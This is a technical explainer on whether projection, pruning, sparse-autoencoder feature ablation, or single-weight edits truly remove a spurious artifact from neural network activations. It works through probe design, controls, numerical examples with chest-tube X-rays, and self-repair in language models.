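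Description length depends on choices such as the block sizes, the prior and the form of the probe. It also grows with the number of examples the probe needs to learn from, whereas the later layers of a trained network have already learned. For example, those layers may contain units that compute the absolute value of some activation, which a fresh probe might need thousands of examples to learn. A long description length is therefore weak evidence that an unchanged network can't reach the artifact. It is more informative about a network that someone trains further, because that training has to find a new way to read the artifact.

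### Usable information

Pimentel and colleagues named one possible earlier definition of how easy information is to extract, by Xu and colleagues (2020). Its central quantity, usable information, limits the predictors to a chosen family V:

I_V(x → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | x)

H_V(Z | x) is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of V can achieve from the activations, and H_V(Z) is the lowest that any member can achieve without them. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only logistic classifiers, usable information is zero exactly when the two group means are equal. LEACE and mean projection therefore reduce linear usable information to zero on the data used to fit them.

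How much information a probe can use about the label depends on its family. The earlier activation has standard deviation 1 without a tube and 3 with one. If half the pictures show a tube, the label has 1 bit of entropy, and logistic classifiers can use 0 bits of it. A larger family also includes rules that compare the activation's absolute value with a threshold. The rule "above 1.57" flags 60 percent of the pictures with a tube and 12 percent of the others. A flagged picture shows a tube with probability 0.84 and an unflagged one with probability 0.31, which leaves an average uncertainty of 0.80 bits. The larger family can therefore use at least 0.20 bits.

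If the next layer computes that flag, a logistic classifier can use the same 0.20 bits from the flag alone. Processing can't increase mutual information, but it can increase usable information by doing some of the computation the predictor would otherwise need to do. A result of zero at the repaired layer therefore doesn't show that the information is unusable at the next layer, unless V includes what that layer can compute.

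The definition leaves the choice of V to the researcher. It also assumes the best predictor in V, but training finds only an approximation, and a limited dataset can make the estimate too low, as it did for the Turkish BERT probes. Finally, it does not account for how much data is needed to learn a rule. A rule that takes a million pictures to find counts as much as one that takes ten, whereas description length measures this difference.

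### Matching the probe to the rest of the network

For a removal test, the natural choice of V is the set of functions that the rest of the network can compute. If only a linear output layer follows the repair, a linear probe is strong enough. The neural network probe's score of 0.771 would then matter only if someone planned to replace the linear output with something more complex.

A repair in the middle of a network needs a stronger probe. In MedCLIP, drains seem to affect the network around the thirteenth of 16 blocks. A suitable probe for a repair there would be a copy of the last three blocks with a new output that predicts the drain. It should be trained twice, once starting from random weights and once from MedCLIP's trained weights, because the trained blocks may already contain part of the necessary computation.

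The probe should also receive everything that the next layer receives. Averaging each channel nearly hides a timestamp that affects 2 of 49 positions, but the next convolutional layer gets all 49 values. A probe on channel averages is therefore weaker than the network, even if it has more units.

When an organization releases activations, it can't know what probes recipients will train, so it has to test with the strongest ones they might plausibly use. He et al. took this approach. Their neural network had hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, with about 213,000 weights in total. In each round, it learned from roughly 200 X-rays with a tube. They did not tune its settings, so a determined attacker could probably do better than 0.771.

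Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested erasure of gender and race from language models' activations. They trained several kinds of nonlinear probe and reported the highest accuracy any of them reached. After the best earlier erasure method was applied to BERT's activations, probe accuracy was still 8 to 14 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common group, depending on the dataset and on whether BERT had received further training.

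Some nonlinear erasers map the activations into a larger set of features and then erase the attribute linearly there. This guards only against linear probes of those features, so a probe that applies another nonlinear step can still find the attribute. An eraser therefore needs testing against probes of a different kind from the one it was built to defeat.

When several probes are tried, the best one should be chosen on validation data, as He and colleagues did, because the highest of many test scores is partly luck. Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare artifacts. In CANDID-PTX, always guessing "no tube" is right 92.6 percent of the time, and a probe can rank images well above chance without exceeding that accuracy. AUROC or a measure in bits would show what such a probe has found.

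Even a well-chosen probe tests only one combination of probe size and training data. Hewitt and Liang varied the hidden layer from 2 to 1,000 units and trained on about 400, 4,000 and 40,000 sentences. Voita and Titov used blocks that grow from 0.1 to 100 percent of the data. A removal test could vary both probe size and training data, on the activations before and after the repair. If a probe with ten hidden units nearly matches its pre-repair score after a few hundred pictures, the projection did little. If the score rises only with hundreds of units and thousands of pictures, the projection made the artifact harder to learn. If the score is still rising at the largest setting, it is a lower bound on what a probe could recover with more data.

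### Controls

Each control rules out a different explanation for a probe's score.

- Held-out data rule out scores that follow from the fitting procedure. The split must be by patient, not by picture, because a probe may recognize a patient from an earlier X-ray.
- Permuted labels show how high a probe can score by luck. Shuffling them within each diagnosis breaks the link between tube and activations but keeps the one between tube and disease. The threshold of 0.578 that He and colleagues used for the chest X-rays was the 97.5th percentile of 20 such runs. On the larger CelebA collection it was 0.523.
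- The same probe on raw pictures shows how much it can learn without the network. If it does as well on pixels as on the repaired activations, the network gives it no head start. A low score on pixels is less informative, since a small probe may struggle with so many inputs.
- The same probe on an untrained network shows what gets through without any learning. In Hewitt and Liang's study, linear probes reached 96.3 percent on an untrained network, 97.2 on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second. A repaired network that scores no higher than an untrained one may have lost whatever training taught it about the artifact, although later layers could still use what remains.
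- Within-class scoring rules out probes that detect only the diagnosis. Each diagnosis also needs its own score, because an average can hide a group in which the probe does well.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomizing the labels and randomizing the activations are equivalent controls. An untrained network is still worth testing alongside permuted labels, because its activations depend on the picture even though its weights are random.

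The repair also needs a control. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, disabled blocks in image networks by replacing each block's output with its average. They compared the resulting accuracy loss with the loss from an equally large change with shuffled channels. In MambaVision-T, the two losses were nearly identical, so most of the damage did not depend on what the block had computed. For a projection, the equivalent check is to remove directions fitted to random groups of pictures and rerun the probe. If the score falls as much as it did after removing the artifact direction, the drop is not evidence that the projection removed the artifact information.

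Kousar and Zia also ran their test on DeiT-Small, where disabling a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled change did. This showed that the test could detect a difference. You can check a removal test the same way by adding a known nonlinear trace to the repaired activations, such as an extra activation whose spread, but not its mean, depends on the tube. If the probe can't find the planted trace, its failure to find a real one is only weak evidence that none remains.

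## Does pruning units remove an artifact that many units carry?

A projection can remove any direction in activation space, but pruning can only switch off whole units. Pruning works well if a few units carry the artifact and poorly if the artifact slightly affects many units. The result also depends on how one picks the units, and most methods score each unit separately.

### How researchers choose the units

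The simplest method is correlation, which ranks units by how much their average activations differ, in standard deviations, between pictures with and without a tube. This finds units that encode the tube, whether or not the network uses them.

Attribution ranks units by their effect on the output instead. Switching off thousands of units one at a time is slow, so researchers estimate the effect for all of them at once:

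effect ≈ (slope of the output with respect to the activation) × (0 − activation)

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) estimated a unit's effect on the output by averaging the slope over ten steps between two values of the unit's activation, because a single slope underestimated the effect in early layers. A unit that responds strongly to an artifact such as a tube gets a score of zero if the output doesn't depend on that unit. Pruning by attribution can therefore stop a network from using an artifact that it still encodes.

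Both methods need examples of the artifact or at least a suspicion of what it is. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, considered someone who receives a network from a third party and has only clean pictures. Their method multiplies each unit's activation by a factor

c = E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

where E[a²] is the unit's average squared activation on the clean pictures and λ sets the strength of the pruning. With λ = 1, a unit with an average square of 9 keeps 90 percent of its activation, and one with an average square of 0.01 keeps 1 percent. The idea is that units that stay quiet on clean pictures probably respond to something that clean pictures don't contain.

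Pruning for compression, which deletes small weights to save memory, is not a substitute for any of these. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) deleted the smallest 30 percent of the weights in the language model Gemma 3 1B. Afterward, they could still find 76.0 percent of its most rarely active features but only 14.6 percent of its most frequently active ones. They did not study artifacts, but a rare artifact might well survive this kind of pruning too.

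### A hundred weak units

Suppose that a tube raises the average activation of each of 100 units by half a standard deviation, and that the rest of the variation is normally distributed and independent across units.

A single unit separates pictures with and without a tube with an AUROC of Φ(0.5/√2), or about 0.64, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If a probe sums k units, the tube's effect grows k-fold but the noise grows only by a factor of √k. The separation is then 0.5√k standard deviations, and the AUROC is Φ(0.5√k/√2). For all 100 units, this exceeds 0.999. The ten units left after pruning 90 still reach about 0.87.

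Pruning by rank is unreliable here because the units that carry the tube are equally informative, so chance determines their order. A cutoff chosen to flag only strong detectors, such as an AUROC of 0.75, would probably flag none of them. Because of sampling error, a lower cutoff would miss some of them and flag some units that don't carry the tube. Suppose the layer has 768 units, 668 of which don't respond to tubes, and the sample has 100 pictures with a tube and 100 without. The standard error of each unit's estimated difference between the two groups is then about 0.14 standard deviations. Flagging every unit whose estimate is more than three standard errors from zero would catch about 70 of the 100 units that carry the tube and about two that don't. A probe could still detect the tube from the remaining 30 with an AUROC of 0.97.

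Projection works better than pruning in this example. Once the direction (1, 1, …, 1) is removed, no probe can detect the tube, because the noise is normal and the same in both groups. The projection leaves the other 99 dimensions of these units intact, while pruning would have to remove all 100 units, along with whatever else they represent.

In real networks the noise is rarely independent, since things like image contrast affect many units at once. If every pair of units has a noise correlation of ρ and the tube raises all of them equally, the separation for k units becomes

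0.5 √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

Adding units then helps much less, because the shared part of the noise doesn't average out. This table compares the AUROC with independent noise and with noise that has a correlation of 0.1.

| Units left | Independent noise | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.994 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

With a correlation of 0.1 between units, even an unlimited number of them could not exceed the AUROC of 0.87 that ten independent units reach. The tube is harder to detect before pruning than it would be with independent units, but pruning makes less difference. Removing 90 of the 100 units lowers the AUROC only from 0.86 to 0.79.

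Correlated noise can also make the artifact easier to read. Suppose the tube raises half of the units and lowers the other half, while the shared noise moves all of them in the same direction. A probe that subtracts one half from the other cancels the shared noise. With a noise correlation of 0.1, this probe reaches an AUROC of 0.88 on ten units, five of each kind, which is slightly higher than with independent noise.

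A unit can therefore seem uninformative about the artifact by itself but be very informative in combination with others. In the earlier example with chest size, the second unit doesn't respond to the tube, but subtracting it from the first isolates the tube's effect. If chest size varied ten times as much, the first unit alone would have an AUROC of only 0.56, and ranking units individually would put both near the bottom.

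### Where shortcuts sit in a network

Pruning is usually limited to one or a few layers, so it matters whether a shortcut is confined to particular layers. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested this by training parts of the same network on different data.

They used three image collections and gave each a clean version and a skewed one, in which an artifact nearly always matched the label:

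- CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals, with a handwritten digit blended into the upper left corner that matched the picture's class.
- Waterbirds, in which birds appear on backgrounds that match their type.
- CelebA, sampled so that blond hair went with women and other hair colors with men.

The experiments used three convolutional networks (VGG-11, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-T) and one vision transformer (DeiT-Ti), each divided into six blocks of layers. The skewed training data made every network worse on clean test pictures. With a strong watermark in nearly all of the CIFAR-10 pictures, VGG-11's error rate rose from 7.2 to 52.4 percent, and ConvNeXt-T's from 1.9 to 11.6 percent.

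To find out how much each block contributed, they trained two networks in parallel from the same starting weights. They trained the first on clean pictures. In the second, they trained some blocks on skewed versions of the same pictures and copied the rest from the first network after every step, which let all the blocks adapt to one another as in ordinary training. They also ran the reverse, copying blocks from a network trained on skewed pictures and training the rest on clean ones.

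This gives two measures, both expressed as a share of the extra errors the skew causes. Encoding is the share that disappears when a block comes from the clean network while all the others learn from skewed data. Forgetting is the share that appears when a block comes from the skewed network while all the others learn from clean data. The table shows the results for single blocks with the strong watermark.

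| Network | Largest encoding by one block | Sum of encoding over six blocks | Largest forgetting by one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 48.8% | 150.8% | 1.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 66.0% | 143.9% | 5.1% |
| VGG-11 | 53.0% | 108.2% | 10.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 76.4% | 136.4% | 1.6% |

No single block accounted for the whole effect. Most of the encoding sums exceed 100 percent because the blocks' contributions overlap, and a clean version of any one of several blocks weakens the shortcut. A single block from the skewed network did little harm because the other five, trained on clean pictures, could compensate for it. The result is less clear for ConvNeXt-T, where one block accounted for three quarters of the encoding.

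Tsoy and Konstantinov then measured how the effect grows as more blocks, starting from the input, come from one network. Encoding happened mostly in the earlier and middle blocks, but the exact location depended on the artifact. In DeiT-Ti, the second and third blocks accounted for 80 percent of the watermark's encoding. For the link between hair color and gender, the fifth block accounted for about 60 percent or more in all four networks. The dataset and the type of network together explained more than 80 percent of the variation.

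When the artifact was nearly always present, most of the forgetting happened in the last layer. Keeping the first five blocks of a skewed network and training only the last layer on clean pictures removed 67 to 88 percent of the extra errors. The earlier blocks still carried most of what the task required, but the last layer had learned to rely on something else.

These results are for whole blocks, so they don't show whether a few units within each block encode most of the artifact. A repair may not need to change every block. In a network without skip connections, a complete repair at one layer would stop the artifact, however many blocks had helped to encode it. But the results are a reason not to pick that layer by convention, since a layer chosen for a watermark in one network may be the wrong one for a different artifact or network.

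### When a few units carry the artifact

Linhardt and colleagues found a case in which pruning was enough. They pasted three pixels into the top left corner of 70 percent of the 8s in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and trained a small convolutional network on the altered set. When they added the pixels to every test picture, the network lost about 30 percent of its accuracy. After they scaled down the units that were quiet on clean digits, its accuracy was almost the same with and without the pixels, and within 4 percentage points of the original accuracy on clean digits.

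They then replaced the corner pixels with other artifacts, such as blurring the digit, removing its lower part or shifting its color, and accuracy fell after pruning. To explain the difference, they measured how concentrated each artifact's effect is in a layer. They took the change in activations when the artifact appears and divided its length (the square root of the sum of squares) by the sum of its absolute values. This ratio is 1 if only one unit changes and 1/√k if k units change equally, so it would be 0.1 for the 100 weak units. The ratio was high for the corner pixels, probably because a few convolutional filters could detect them, and lower for the other artifacts.

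One could compute this ratio before choosing between pruning and projection, if the artifact can be added to clean pictures. But a high ratio means only that a few units account for most of the change. Many others may still change slightly, and together they may be enough for a probe to detect the artifact.

For artifacts without an axis of their own, Linhardt and colleagues applied the same scaling to a layer's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most on clean pictures. This amounts to a gentle projection along many directions at once. It gave consistently high accuracy on all the altered versions of MNIST. In other tests it helped less:

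- On skin photographs, where colored patches appeared only next to one type of mole, it raised accuracy on pictures with a patch by more than 10 percentage points. No method that the team tried removed the effect completely. Retraining the whole network on patch-free pictures barely changed its accuracy on pictures with a patch.
- On photographs of mountain bikes, some of which had a gray frame, no method improved accuracy on framed pictures.
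- On movie reviews, they appended the same sentence to a quarter of the positive training examples. When they added this sentence to every test review, the accuracy of a language model fell from 92.4 to 50 percent. After the repair, it was 88.8 percent with the sentence and 90.1 percent without it.

The component method assumes that the artifact moves activations in a direction along which clean pictures barely vary. This assumption can fail for the 100 weak units. If their noise has a correlation of 0.1, the variance of clean pictures is 10.9 along the tube's direction, (1, 1, …, 1), and 0.9 in every perpendicular direction. With λ = 1, the method keeps 92 percent of the activations along the tube's direction and 47 percent along the others, so it would preserve the artifact more than anything else in the layer.

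Linhardt and colleagues measured accuracy and changes in the network's outputs, but did not train a probe on the pruned activations. Such a probe might well find the artifact, because an unregularized linear probe can undo the scaling by using a larger weight. The information disappears only if the scaling factor is exactly zero, which happens for units that never respond to clean pictures. The unchanged later layers receive a much weaker signal, so the network relies on the artifact less even if a probe can still detect it.

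### Switching off sparse-autoencoder features

If an artifact is spread over many units, one can first re-express the activations in directions that might isolate it better. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that expresses a layer's activations as a sum of learned directions, called features, plus an error term for what the sum misses. It has many more features than the layer has units, but only a few are active for any input. Ideally, each feature represents one recognizable thing, so switching off a few features removes an artifact that would otherwise require pruning hundreds of units.

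Marks and colleagues found signs of this in Pythia-70M, a small language model, when they looked for the parts that make a verb agree with a singular or plural subject. Fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 units were needed to explain half of it. They caution that the comparison isn't quite fair, because each error term can hold much more information than one unit can.

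They then used features to repair a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses based on short biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. In their method, called SHIFT, a person inspected the 67 features that mattered most to the classifier, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and switched those off. For comparison, they also switched off 55 features and 55 units chosen using gender labels, an advantage SHIFT doesn't have.

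This table shows accuracy on a balanced test set, in percent. The gender column shows how often the answer was "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman, so 50 means the answers give no information about gender. The last column shows accuracy on the worst-performing combination of gender and profession.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
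| 55 features, picked by a person (SHIFT) | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features, picked with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 units, picked with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Pruning 55 units left the classifier largely dependent on gender, while switching off 55 features almost ended that dependence. The comparison isn't exact because the team set the units to their average values and the features to zero. Setting a unit to its average is usually the milder change, but either way the unit no longer varies with the input, so the choice of value probably doesn't explain the whole difference in results.

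The gender column comes from the classifier's own answers, so it shows whether the classifier used gender, but not whether its activations still contained it. Marks and colleagues did not report a fresh probe for gender. The closest they came was to train the repaired classifier further on the original biased data, where gender predicted the label perfectly. It then reached 93.1 percent on profession and only 52.0 percent on gender. If gender had still been as easy to read as before, this training would probably have made the classifier depend on it again. But the result doesn't prove that gender was gone, since profession fitted the labels equally well.

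Other researchers turned the procedure into an automatic test of sparse autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) introduced a version without human inspection, which trains a probe for the unwanted attribute and switches off the features with the largest attribution to it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, included such a test in a widely used set of benchmarks and named it Spurious Correlation Removal. It starts with a linear probe trained on biased data and measures its accuracy on the intended label after 5 to 500 features have been set to zero:

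score = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

A score of 1 means that the repair recovers all the lost accuracy. The same formula would give 0.86 for SHIFT and 0.44 for the 55 units on the biographies. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which also uses the test, explains that the biased probe is not retrained after the features are switched off. The score therefore measures how much one fixed classifier relies on the attribute, and is weak evidence of whether a new classifier could detect it.

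The artifact can also survive in the error term. That study adds the original error back after switching off features, so that the edit changes nothing else. Any information about the artifact that the autoencoder failed to reproduce therefore remains. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained, the error accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the biography experiment with autoencoders specialized for a narrower subject. These autoencoders reduced the dependence on gender more than a general-purpose one did, and the study found that their additional features explained some of what the general-purpose one had left in its error term.

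Karvonen and colleagues chose to set features to zero because this removes an attribute's influence only if one has found all the features that represent it. Scores on real models suggest that finding them all is hard. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the test five times on an autoencoder with about 65,000 features for the language model Gemma 2 2B. The average score was 0.174 with ten features set to zero and 0.351 with 500.

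The low scores could mean that the attributes are spread over many features, but Chanin's results cast doubt on the test. He built artificial activations from 16,384 known features, so he could construct an autoencoder whose features were exactly right. With ten features switched off, this perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 switched off, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores. He recommends against using the test to compare autoencoders. A modest score is therefore weak evidence that an attribute is widely spread, and a high score is weak evidence that the features isolate it.

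### Changing a single weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change only one connection in the network, a smaller edit than pruning a few units. They treat the artifact as its own class. They copy the network, freeze everything except the last layer, and train that layer to recognize the artifact. They then use a score to choose the connection that matters most for the artifact class. The score is high for connections with large activations and gradients on pictures of that class, and it favors connections whose activations are specific to few classes.

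The edit changes the weight of this connection so that the unit's new incoming weight vector is perpendicular to the old one. If the old weight is w and the squares of the unit's other incoming weights sum to S, the new weight is −S/w. For example, replacing the 3 in (3, 1, 1) gives (−2/3, 1, 1), and the dot product of the two vectors is −2 + 1 + 1 = 0.

Changing one weight can be enough to change the output, even when an artifact is spread over 100 units. Suppose a later unit adds up the 100 weak units with a weight of 1 each. A tube raises each of them by 0.5, so the total rises by 50. The edit changes one of the weights from 1 to −99. The other 99 units still raise the total by 49.5, but the unit with the edited weight now lowers it by 49.5, so the tube's average effect on the total is zero.

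This edit raises the standard deviation of the noise in the total from 10 to about 99.5, and nearly all of that noise comes from the one edited unit. The tube's effect cancels exactly only because its shift is proportional to the old weights. A weight of −49 would halve the effect. Hakemi and colleagues want this kind of control because a misleading feature is sometimes useful, as when the sea in the background helps to identify a seagull.

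Their stated aim is to reduce error in the worst-performing group, which depends on what information the network uses. The edit leaves the activations of the layer before the edited connection unchanged, so it can't reduce what that layer encodes. In the example, a new probe trained on the 100 units would still detect the tube with an AUROC above 0.999.

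## Can later layers rebuild what was removed?

Projecting out a direction or pruning a unit changes one layer, but later layers still process whatever information remains. In re-derivation, a later layer computes the artifact again from traces that the repair left in the activations. A probe may then fail to detect the artifact at the repaired layer but detect it two layers later.

Later layers can turn a nonlinear trace of the artifact into a linear one, and information about the artifact can reach them along a path that the repair doesn't cover. Other parts of a network can also make up for a missing component, but this restores the output, not the information. Most of the measurements come from language models and concern a word's part of speech instead of an artifact. Kousar and Zia worked with image networks, but used ordinary photographs without a planted artifact. The chest tube examples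 below are calculated, not measured.

### A nonlinear trace becomes linear

Suppose a layer has three units, (t, a, b). The first is 1 with a tube and 0 without. The other two are each +1 or −1, with the same sign when there is a tube and opposite signs when there isn't. The product ab therefore indicates the tube as reliably as t does. If the four possible combinations of values are equally common, the mean activations are (1, 0, 0) with a tube and (0, 0, 0) without. Projecting out the first unit's direction makes the two means equal, so linear guardedness holds.

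The next layer contains two rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. One receives a + b and the other receives −a − b.

| Picture | (t, a, b) | After projection | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(−a − b) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tube | (1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| No tube | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
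| No tube | (0, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two outputs sum to |a + b|, which is 2 with a tube and 0 without one. A linear probe performs at chance on the repaired layer and perfectly on the next one.

This also happens with other weights. Suppose a ReLU multiplies a by w₁ and b by w₂ and adds no constant. In pictures with a tube, its input is w₁ + w₂ or the negative of that, equally often. The ReLU turns negative inputs into zero, so its average output is |w₁ + w₂|/2. Without a tube, the average is |w₁ − w₂|/2. The difference between these averages equals the smaller of |w₁| and |w₂|, so any such unit with two nonzero weights, even random ones, breaks linear guardedness. The leak can be weak, though. With weights of 1 and 0.5, a single unit detects the tube with an AUROC of only 0.625. If the unit adds a constant large enough to keep its input positive for all four kinds of picture,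 it acts linearly and the leak disappears.

Real measurements can have this structure. In Chen and colleagues' brain scans, the correlation between two measurements differs from scanner to scanner, so the average product of the two centered measurements differs as well. The neural network probe that He and colleagues trained after LEACE shows that new layers can combine such traces of a tube, but not whether a classifier's existing layers would.

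Normalization, a step in many networks that rescales each picture's activations, can have the same effect without any ReLU. Suppose the activations after a projection are (2, 1) or (−2, 1) for pictures with a tube and (0, 1) for pictures without one, so that both groups have the mean (0, 1). If the next step divides each picture's activations by their length, the first two become (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.89, 0.45), and the third stays at (0, 1). The second unit now separates the groups perfectly. Layer normalization can do this because it computes a separate scale for each input. Batch normalization, common in convolutional networks, uses fixed scales after training and is therefore linear.

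### Paths around the repair

Many image networks, and nearly all language models, are residual networks. Each block of layers adds its output to its input, so the next block receives x + F(x), where x is the input and F(x) is what the block computed. The direct route from x to the sum is the skip connection. A projection can sit on either side of the addition:

- Position A: input → block → projection → add the input → next block
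- Position B: input → block → add the input → projection → next block

Suppose a picture with a tube enters the block with a component of 5 along the artifact direction v, the block adds 3, and the clean value is 0. Without projection, the next block receives 8. Projecting at position A removes the block's 3, but the skip connection still delivers the 5. Projecting at position B acts on the whole sum, so the next block receives 0. With P = I − vvᵀ, position A gives x + PF(x), whose component along v is still vᵀx, while position B gives P(x + F(x)), whose component along v is 0.

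A third option is to project only the copy of x that enters the next block. That block then can't read v, but the skip connection carries the unprojected sum to all later blocks, so each of them needs its own projection. A single projection at position B covers every later block, at least until one of them detects the tube from other traces and adds that information back along v.

Later layers can also bring the artifact back from other parts of the image. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. It often has one extra token that the classifier uses to make its prediction. In each block, an attention step adds to every token a weighted average of information from the others. Suppose a projection sets only the extra token to 0 along v, while the patches that contain the tube still have a value of 10. If attention gives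 those patches 30 percent of the weight and passes the direction on unchanged, the extra token rises to 3 one block later. The repair therefore has to act on all tokens. In a convolutional layer, it has to act at every position, because the next convolution mixes neighboring positions.

If the projection comes after the last nonlinear step, directly before a linear output layer, no later layer can rebuild the information about the tube. This placement does not prevent the leakage within each diagnosis or the possible leakage through classifiers with more than two answers.

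### Other components make up for a missing one

An ablation switches off a component, or replaces its output with something unrelated to the current input, to find out what it contributes. Pruning is a kind of ablation. If the rest of the network makes up for the loss, pruning a unit that detects the tube may change the output less than the unit's importance suggests.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how later layers respond when an earlier layer's output is replaced in a language model with about 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt and averaged the results over 15 such replacements. The model's score for each possible next word, called a logit, is the sum of contributions from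 all the layers, apart from a final rescaling, so they could compare each later layer's contribution before and after the replacement.

In one language model, ablating an influential attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the score of the model's preferred word. Some late MLP layers that had been lowering that word's score also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. An earlier study had suggested that such backups might come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, but this model was trained without dropout.

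Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the actual change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's own contribution. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair across several families of models, but the amount varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes removing a head even raised the score.

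They traced part of the effect to the final normalization. Let S be the scale by which the network divides its activations before computing the scores, and S′ the scale after the ablation. The score then changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × (original score) + (S/S′) × (change in the head's contribution)

Removing a head's output usually shortens the activation vector, so S′ is smaller than S and everything that remains grows. With an original score of 15, a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 and a head that contributed 0.5, the score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2 percent rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. On average, this mechanism could offset around 30 percent of a head's contribution, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication because the ratio is so unstable.

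Whether the scale shrinks can depend on the type of ablation. Setting one head's output to zero in a small model shrank the scale for all of the 2 percent of words to which the head contributed most. Substituting the head's output on other text shrank it for only 91 percent of those words. Pruning also sets outputs to zero. The rescaling enlarges any trace of a tube that the remaining units carry, but it doesn't create information about the tube.

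Another part of the effect came from individual neurons that counteracted the head less after it was ablated. In Llama-7B, a single neuron restored at least 10 percent of one head's contribution in more than 40 percent of the cases examined. The neurons responsible varied with the text. For a head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important in more than 16 percent of cases.

Rushing and Nanda also propose a more speculative explanation, that several heads may be able to do the same job and the earliest one to detect the need for it usually does it. If an ablation removes that head, the signal for the job remains in the activations, and a later head responds to it. This explanation would matter most for pruning an artifact, because a second tube detector could take over after the first one is removed. The evidence is mixed. Some heads reduce their contribution when their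 own output is already present in their input, but heads that perform very common operations, such as looking up the previous word, don't seem to have backups.

### Backup or fixed counterweight?

Because an ablation only compares a model with and without a component, it can't distinguish a backup that switches on when the component is removed from a unit that always responds in proportion to the component's signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, distinguished these cases by varying the signal gradually. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the total effect on the verdict.

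They then set the core to chosen values and measured what later units contributed to the correct verdict. The dose λ is 1 when the core keeps its normal value, 0 when it sits halfway between its values on the two paired statements, and −1 when it takes the value from the opposite statement. For most later units, the contribution followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is a fixed slope. When γ is negative, the unit counteracts the core. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the unit contributes −2 in the intact network and +1 at dose 0, where the core's signal is off. Someone who only switched off the core's signal would conclude that the unit had become a backup, even though its response to the core never changed.

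Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the doses in between with a median error of 9 percent of each unit's range. A unit that switched on only after the core's signal fell below some threshold would not produce such a line. The slopes were also larger for units whose incoming weights aligned with the core's output, as expected if the connections were fixed during training. Normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses checked. This may be consistent with Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent, because swapping a neuron's value doesn't necessarily shorten the activation vector the way deleting a head does.

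The evidence covers one task and one position in the text, and the team chose units whose effect on the vocabulary was easy to interpret. The relationship also stops being linear when the dose goes far beyond −1. The team accepts that behavior partly survives an ablation, but argues that the capacity to compensate was already at work before the ablation.

The dose formula also applies to pruning. Suppose a unit's activation is 5 for a picture with a tube and 1 for the same picture without it. The midpoint m is 3, and Δ, the tube-free value minus the original, is −4. Setting the unit to a value v gives a dose of 2(m − v)/Δ. Setting it to 1 gives a dose of −1, which mimics the tube-free picture. Pruning usually sets it to 0, which gives −1.5. This overshoots, and the counterweights respond to a signal weaker than any tube-free picture would produce. But after pruning, the unit has the same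 value for every picture, so the counterweights mostly shift all the scores by a similar amount. They can still make the output depend on the tube if they receive information about it through another route.

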